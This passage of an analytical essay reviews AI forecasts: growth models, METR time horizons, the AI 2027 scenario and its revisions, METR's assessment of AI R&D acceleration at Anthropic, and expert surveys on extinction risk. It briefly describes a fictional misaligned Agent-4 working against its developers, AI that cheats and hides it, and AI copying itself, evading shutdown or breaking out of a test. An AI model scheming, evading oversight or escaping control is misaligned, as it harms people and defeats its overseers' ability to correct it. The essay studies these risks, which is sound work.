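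*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, however, fits a model to a longer record, using estimates of total world output since 10,000 BC. Output barely grew for most of that time, but growth sped up as the economy got larger. One explanation is that more people had more ideas, which raised output and allowed the population to grow further. If the first doubling of output took 1,000 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit within 2,000 years. Output in Roodman's model also becomes infinite in a finite time, and on the median path this happens in 2047.

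Roodman did not treat that as a forecast, because infinite output is impossible. Growth in recent decades had also been slower than his model would have predicted, and the figures for early history are largely guesswork. The link between output and population weakened once richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it if machines produced ideas and the resulting wealth paid for more machines.

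In their work on AI and growth, Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones explain why this might not happen. The slowest essential tasks limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion. If AI did a fifth of all necessary work instantly and for free, while the rest took as long as before, output could rise by at most a quarter. Growth would explode only if AI also took over most of the slow tasks, and we can't tell from past growth rates, over either period, whether it will.

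METR's doubling time, likewise, will shorten much only if AI can also speed up the slow parts of AI research, such as large experiments.

### The sceptics' record

People who expected AI to level off have often been wrong. In November 2024, reports that larger models were bringing smaller gains led to many articles saying AI progress had stalled. OpenAI announced o3 that December. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that in June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a set of science questions too hard to answer with a web search, and that o3 scored about 10% higher than a model that had already surpassed human specialists. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes many prominent claims about what AI could not do that were soon proved false. Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

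METR's original trend underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 3.3 hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and the low end of its confidence interval was five. On the original trend, models would reach a time horizon of one working month in 2030, at least two years later than the dates calculated above.

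Models soon do well on new benchmarks partly because, as METR's note on limits says, developers mostly choose tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. The time horizon is less open to this objection than an ordinary test score, because it measures old and new tasks on a common scale, the time they take humans. Anyone who predicts a plateau now should be able to name what will cause it and explain why that cause did not stop the growth from minutes to hours.

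### From a score to survival

Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI poses an existential risk. This is slightly overstated, because a system that loses track of its task after an hour could hardly carry out a long, concealed campaign for power. Longer horizons support Carlsmith's first premise, that capable planning systems are feasible. But certainty about that premise would raise his 2021 overall risk estimate only from 5% to 8%. Most of his other premises depend on what goals the systems would have and whether people could stop them, and time horizons don't measure either.

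METR's tasks also contain no opponents, whereas a system trying to take control would have to outwit people trying to detect it and shut it down. A model could have a month-long horizon on software tasks and still be poor at this.

Nobody has identified the horizon at which AI could threaten humanity. The 167-hour mark is a convenient unit of human work and has no known connection to danger. A model that has a year-long horizon and reliably does what its developers intend might be safer than one that has a day-long horizon but cheats and has learned to hide it.

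## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Turning a time horizon into a date requires deciding how long a horizon would matter. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Daniel Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI, has made such decisions publicly since 2025. It moved its dates later by years and then earlier by years, and published its reasons each time. The group expects dangerous AI sooner than most forecasters do, so its dates don't represent a consensus, but they show how far a carefully built forecast can move when the evidence is thin.

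### The story and its two endings

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems mainly to do AI research. By March 2027 its model Agent-3 programs better than the best humans, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it. The copies make methods improve only four times as fast, because experiments still take computer time and someone still has to choose which ones are worth running. In September Agent-4 is also better than the best humans at choosing experiments. Methods then improve about fifty times as fast as humans alone could improve them, and superintelligence is a few months away.

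Agent-4 is misaligned, and OpenBrain's staff find evidence that it is working against them. China has stolen an earlier model and is close behind, so the officials in charge are afraid to stop. In one ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other they isolate Agent-4 and go back to models whose reasoning people can read, and a small group of humans keeps control.

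The early part of this chain is a forecast of when AI will automate coding and then research, and when automated research will start to speed itself up. The later part, in which the resulting system has the wrong goals and nobody stops it, depends on most of Carlsmith's premises. The group's revisions change the dates in the early part but provide little information about how likely the later part is.

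Even in 2025, the title *AI 2027* overstated the authors' confidence. They considered 2027 the most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, but their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. The median can be later than the most likely year because arrival dates can't fall in the past but might be many decades away.

### Three milestones and four sets of dates

The group's updates date different things:

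- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

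The dates below assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The ranges run from each author's 10% date to the 90% date.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
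| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The December dates came from a new model. It put full coding automation about three years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before then. That assumption failed in November.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's newer measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

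Together, those two changes shorten the projected wait by two years. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, would take 12.3 doublings, which is 5.6 years at the old rate. Reaching one working year would take 10.7 doublings, which is 3.6 years at the new rate. The group's own dates are earlier because its model lets the trend speed up. The two-year reduction comes partly from new data and partly from one man changing his mind about the horizon required.

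By August the authors were looking for a better yardstick, since nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that the excess of this factor over 1 grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo put at 20:

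months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. Those values give 4.25 doublings over about 21 months, which puts the date in May 2028.

The weak point is the estimate of present uplift. In a survey that April, Anthropic's staff had put it at about fourfold. METR instead timed developers on tasks with and without AI. In METR (2026), newly recruited developers were only about 4% faster with AI, and the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true figure was higher, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Starting the formula from the staff's figure gives September 2027, and starting it from METR's gives spring 2030. The gap of more than two years comes entirely from disagreement about how much AI was already speeding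 up work in August 2026.

The authors said their August dates had changed little. Kokotajlo had reached similar dates using three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, which the authors took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. They also compared events with the original story and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, up from about 65% in April. In the story, superhuman coding arrives 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of that pace, it would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028.

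Less than three months later, the same authors and three others expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That milestone is harder than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's date for an Automated Coder must have moved earlier by at least two years.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power, staff surveys and unreleased models' scores. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR: Anthropic AI Progress About 2x Faster* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

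The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

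The result depends on unreleased models. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because it includes newer systems, as Infobae explains. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace.

The headline number also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration and make the headline number too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*,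 note METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps" 80% of it by October, and that other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. This guess is much less firm than the 1.9 figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff using the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question had been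 and how long people had spent answering.

Other evidence is indirect. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who helped develop METR's time-horizon method, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

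Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say how much AI was helping, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

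That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but it leaves readers with only a verdict. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, shows why the verdict is still useful. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Without an outside reader, the public would not have known how close to 2 Anthropic's own estimate was.

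### From a speed-up to a year

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's findings that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. The acceleration adds 0.9 to the old pace of 1, and counting only 80% of that increase, about 0.7, gives 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this pace was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

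It was also a great surprise. In August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Someone who fully trusted that forecast should have needed strong evidence to abandon it. To raise a 4% probability to 50%, the evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not. The full METR report may be that strong, but the public version is hard to judge. The authors could instead have concluded that their model was wrong. They did look for its mistakes, but they describe that search as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

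The new date comes from several methods:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid 2028.
- Keeping the old model but discarding every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate gives February 2027. The date is later if the simulation must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

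These methods agree less than they seem to, because nearly all use data from one company and two use its staff's own reports or ratings. Agreement between methods had also looked encouraging in August. The last method is the most doubtful, since it relies on a small part of a model that had just failed a test.

The case for moving the date depends largely on which of METR's figures is right. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure for all developers, and AI still causes 80% of it, then AI has raised the pace to about 1.3 times its old level, barely above the 1.2 that the authors consider for May. The November news would then have been minor and given little reason to move the date.

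The authors published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but considered it very unlikely that these would change the main conclusions. They also called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

Some critics thought the older forecasts were the mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for some time, so anyone who changed their dates a lot had been ignoring them. He made only minor changes to his own. This is a fair criticism of forecasters who dismissed what the companies said. But both companies had reasons to describe their products as powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to go public, so forecasters also had good reason to wait for independent evidence.

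### Experts and crowds

Other forecasters gave much later dates.

| Forecaster | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
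| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Expert panel | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Anyone can submit forecasts on the website Metaculus, and more than 1,800 people had done so for each of its two questions. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked its panel to predict when most panellists would agree that AGI existed, meaning AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

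The median year of 2050 in those rows assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), so that person's median without the assumption would be later than 2050.

The panel and the Metaculus users gave their dates months before METR's report, so their forecasts do not take it into account. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

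### Why the dates are decades apart

Definitions explain some of the gap. AI could replace all of a company's AI researchers while still doing poorly at law or nursing administration, so a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher should come before a date for AGI. The harder Metaculus question even requires a system to assemble a model car. But a Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match top experts at virtually everything, which is about as demanding as the panel's standard. Definitions therefore can't explain why AI Futures gives such a system roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median is more than twenty years later.

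The larger disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. Suppose that in November 2026 a Superhuman AI Researcher is 2.5 years away at the historical pace of progress, and that the present pace is double that. If progress stays at double the historical pace, the milestone arrives in early 2028. If better AI speeds up research and the pace doubles each year, it arrives around October 2027. If each improvement is harder to find than the last and the pace halves each year, it arrives around October 2029. With the pace halving each year, a milestone three years away at the historical pace would never arrive. All of these futures are consistent with the same measurement in November 2026, which is one reason Lifland's range in August ran from 2027 to 2070.

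Which version of the forecast is most accurate depends on whether bottlenecks slow AI progress. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its view had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this view.

The staff's own reports are evidence that bottlenecks exist. Suppose overall progress rises with the square root of research labour, because computing power limits how many ideas anyone can test. If the staff really did 12 times as much work, progress should have been about 3.5 times as fast, but METR measured 1.9 times as fast. Either the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or extra labour speeds up progress even less than the square root implies. In the second case, automating the remaining researchers would bring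 a smaller jump than *AI 2027* describes.

Lifland and colleagues use similar reasoning to make a different point. If progress depends on more than labour, speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. On the square-root assumption, it would take nearly three times the labour. AI that already does this much might well do the rest soon. Both arguments are sound but limited, and which one matters more depends on how productive AI has actually made the staff, which nobody has measured well.

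People also still do the most important part of the work. METR heard that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. McCandlish read METR's report as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. *AI 2027* depends on AI gaining that ability, so a forecaster who expects this to take ten years can accept everything METR measured and still reject the 2027 date.

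### Planning around a moving median

Good forecasters change their estimates when they learn something, so a moving median is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. If they could predict the direction of the next change, they should have made it already. But the changes do show how little evidence the median rests on. Lifland moved his date at least two years earlier because of one report about one company, and a convincing reanalysis that put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.4 might lead him to reverse much of that change.

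The forecasts varied less at the early end. In August, the three authors' medians for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart, and their 90% dates ranged from 2030 to 2070, but their 10% dates all fell between January and June 2027. Full coding automation by the end of 2027 was therefore a serious possibility on all three forecasts, with probabilities from a little over 10% to a little over 50%. The November forecasts raised the probability of an outcome that a planner using these figures would already have considered, whereas a planner who had relied on Lifland's median of 2030 would have had to start again.

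So the early tail is the better guide to what has to be ready soon, especially for anything that takes years to build, such as an inspection system or a treaty. The late tail also matters, because Halstead and Lifland both gave a 10% chance that even automated coding would not arrive until 2050 or later, and people who would accept a measure for two years may not accept it for twenty-five. A plan is therefore weak if it works only when one particular year is right.

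## The forecasting tournament on human extinction

Forecasters disagree far more about whether advanced AI would kill everyone than about when it will arrive. For its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people discuss such risks for four months and offered them money for persuading one another. They were 89 superforecasters, who had proved accurate on questions that resolve within about two years, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Few people changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

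### Scoring a forecast about 2100

Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams, as Rose Hadshar explains in an account written with the institute. Good written reasons could win prizes. Participants might not live to collect a prize for a correct forecast about 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest.

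Some evidence suggests that people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether they are better at forecasting the distant future, and they could predict a group's forecasts perfectly even if the group were wrong.

The people with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. In the top fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five experts were in their group's top fifth. Hadshar gives a good reason not to rely on this result. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

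### What the medians cover

The tournament counted an outcome as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Permanent disempowerment alone would not count, although it counts towards Carlsmith's estimate. The institute also asked about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
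| More than 10% of people die | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Dividing the extinction figures for 2100 by the catastrophe figures gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but the two groups seem to have roughly similar views of how often an AI catastrophe would cause human extinction. They differ mainly over how likely a catastrophe is.

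The 3% is easy to confuse with the median expert's 6% estimate for extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median superforecaster's estimate for any cause was 1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, quoted the 6% and 1% as if they were for AI alone in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

### Why four months of argument changed so little

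The teams made many of the same arguments as Carlsmith and his critics. Sceptics also doubted that an AI system would make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places, and worried teams replied that it would have to succeed only once. Neither side could name an event that would prove the other wrong.

Some participants blamed the format. One wrote in the comments below the institute's announcement that a single forecast had taken about 90 minutes and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he or she had forgotten the details. The teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

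Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less comfortable explanation that people might look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. If the participants had been weighing evidence impartially, four months of exchanging their best arguments should have brought them closer together. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

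Sceptics could be seeking confirmation too, and the pattern among the worried doesn't prove them wrong. A person could sincerely expect a few quiet years and then a disaster, as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of effective altruists, members of a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat. The experts' median is therefore weak evidence of what a typical AI researcher believes.

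### The second attempt

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed even more. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes.

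Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same point to Carlsmith.

The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Karger said the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. To be consistent, a sceptic with these views must expect to end up at about 0.09% if it does not happen:

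(1% × 1%) + (99% × 0.091%) ≈ 0.1%

So the sceptic expects to believe almost the same thing in 2030 as now. Even in the unlikely case, the sceptic's 1% would be far below the other group's 20%. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to generate 75 more questions of this kind (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

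Sceptics generally wanted real demonstrations rather than theoretical arguments. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed an AI breaking out of a test, which is far less than surviving and spreading despite people's efforts to stop it.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that at least one of a set of very bad outcomes would occur within the next thousand years. The set included extinction, a huge fall in population and very low well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

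Those dates seem to rest on beliefs about how fast the world changes. Sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and trusted arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. A benchmark result in 2030 is unlikely to change any of these views. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

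### How the short-range questions turned out

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
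| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, whereas the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

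Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The same rule would be right about human extinction every year until the year it happened.

The institute found practically no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts and their estimates of the long-term risk of extinction. This weakens the common argument that superforecasters' low estimates should be trusted because of their track record, but it does not support the higher estimates either.

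The AI results do show that superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and slower progress makes extinction by 2100 less likely. Superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament gave a median probability of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, which rose to 1% when the institute asked them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. For the experts, the same assumption raised the median from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who became convinced that such systems would arrive by 2070 would therefore have reason to raise their estimate more than fourfold, but it would still be much lower than the experts'.

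A gloomier group has also forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, checked predictions for 2025 from a survey whose respondents tended to expect advanced AI soon and consider catastrophe likely. Most of their median predictions were close. This is some evidence that they judge the pace of AI progress well, but the survey could not test their views on what AI would do to people.

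### Five per cent of what?

AI researchers have given higher figures than the superforecasters. The best-known surveys of researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project. Katja Grace explains in the project's *FAQ* that she led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions as in earlier years.

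For one question, researchers must assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 the median for the worst category was 5%. That category includes other terrible outcomes, though news reports often describe the figure as a 5% chance of extinction. The question also has no deadline and assumes that the machines will arrive. For all these reasons, the 5% can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3%.

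In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, in a form such as "1 in 1,000", their answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. This may be because people are used to seeing large percentages in election forecasts and long odds in lotteries. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between those two groups' forecasts.

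### Can these numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters have no reference class, theory or relevant track record for estimating existential risk from AI. In the preface to their 2026 repost of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say p(doom) gives vague intuitions and fears "a facade of quantification". They do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels.

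Waiting until 2100 would do little to fix the problem with track records. The superforecasters gave human survival a 99.62% chance and the AI experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. It would take about a hundred comparable cases to tell the two forecasts apart. The chance of seeing no extinctions in a hundred cases would be 5% if each carried a 3% risk, and 68% if each carried a 0.38% risk.

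The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion from the spread of estimates. She compares the tournament's estimates with those of nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), she says predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a rough judgement of probability.

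In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger replies to critics that people making decisions about complex subjects already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Writing a forecast down as a number at least lets others disagree with it.

Doing nothing can reveal an unstated forecast too. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, at a cost equal to one ten-thousandth of what extinction would destroy. It is worth having if

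risk × 1/10 > 1/10,000

which means any risk above 0.1%. A government that rejects it because the danger is too small is acting as if the risk were lower than that, and it has no more of a track record behind its number than the forecasters have behind theirs. If the precaution cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 1%, and the choice between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would decide the matter.

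This reply rebuts the idea that inaction needs no justification, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, which is about what a state owes people whose freedom it limits. A government may also reject a precaution because it doubts the precaution would work, and no estimate of extinction risk can resolve that doubt.

### Disasters small enough to check

Forecasters can build a track record on smaller disasters, because people would be alive afterwards to check the forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, so they were more worried than the experts on this question. Both groups put a quarter of that chance before 2031, or roughly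 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

The experts in the 2026 Delphi study were more pessimistic about the near future. They put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina cost) or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, so someone could accept every estimate and still think human extinction practically impossible.

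Even when an event is visible, whether it counts depends on the question's exact wording. The median respondent to the May survey gave even odds that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

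The economist Tim Harford discusses a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in a column first published in the Financial Times in September 2026. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, is involved. AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing a tenth of the population at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which we can observe.

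Sources disagree about how far to trust AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says they match the best humans on ordinary questions but are probably weaker on conditional ones, such as how a new law would change a risk, which are the questions governments most need answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* denies that they match superforecasters, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a financial interest in the answer.

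Forecasting small disasters accurately would also not necessarily make someone good at forecasting extinction. A forecaster could predict losses from AI-assisted fraud very well and know nothing about whether a capable system would try to take control. A moderately large disaster might even make a larger one less likely. Some of the institute's forecasters expected warning events to make governments impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

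### Using the forecasts without settling on a number

A planner can test a measure against the whole range of estimates. The cheap precaution above passes at both the sceptics' final 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, so people in either group could support it. The more expensive one fails at the low end, so anyone proposing it has to explain why the low estimates are wrong.

How the estimates change with the pace of AI progress may also be more useful than the estimates themselves. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress was riskier because it left society less time to adapt. The fivefold difference is untested, but someone who thinks both figures are ten times too high can still accept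 that faster progress raises the risk.

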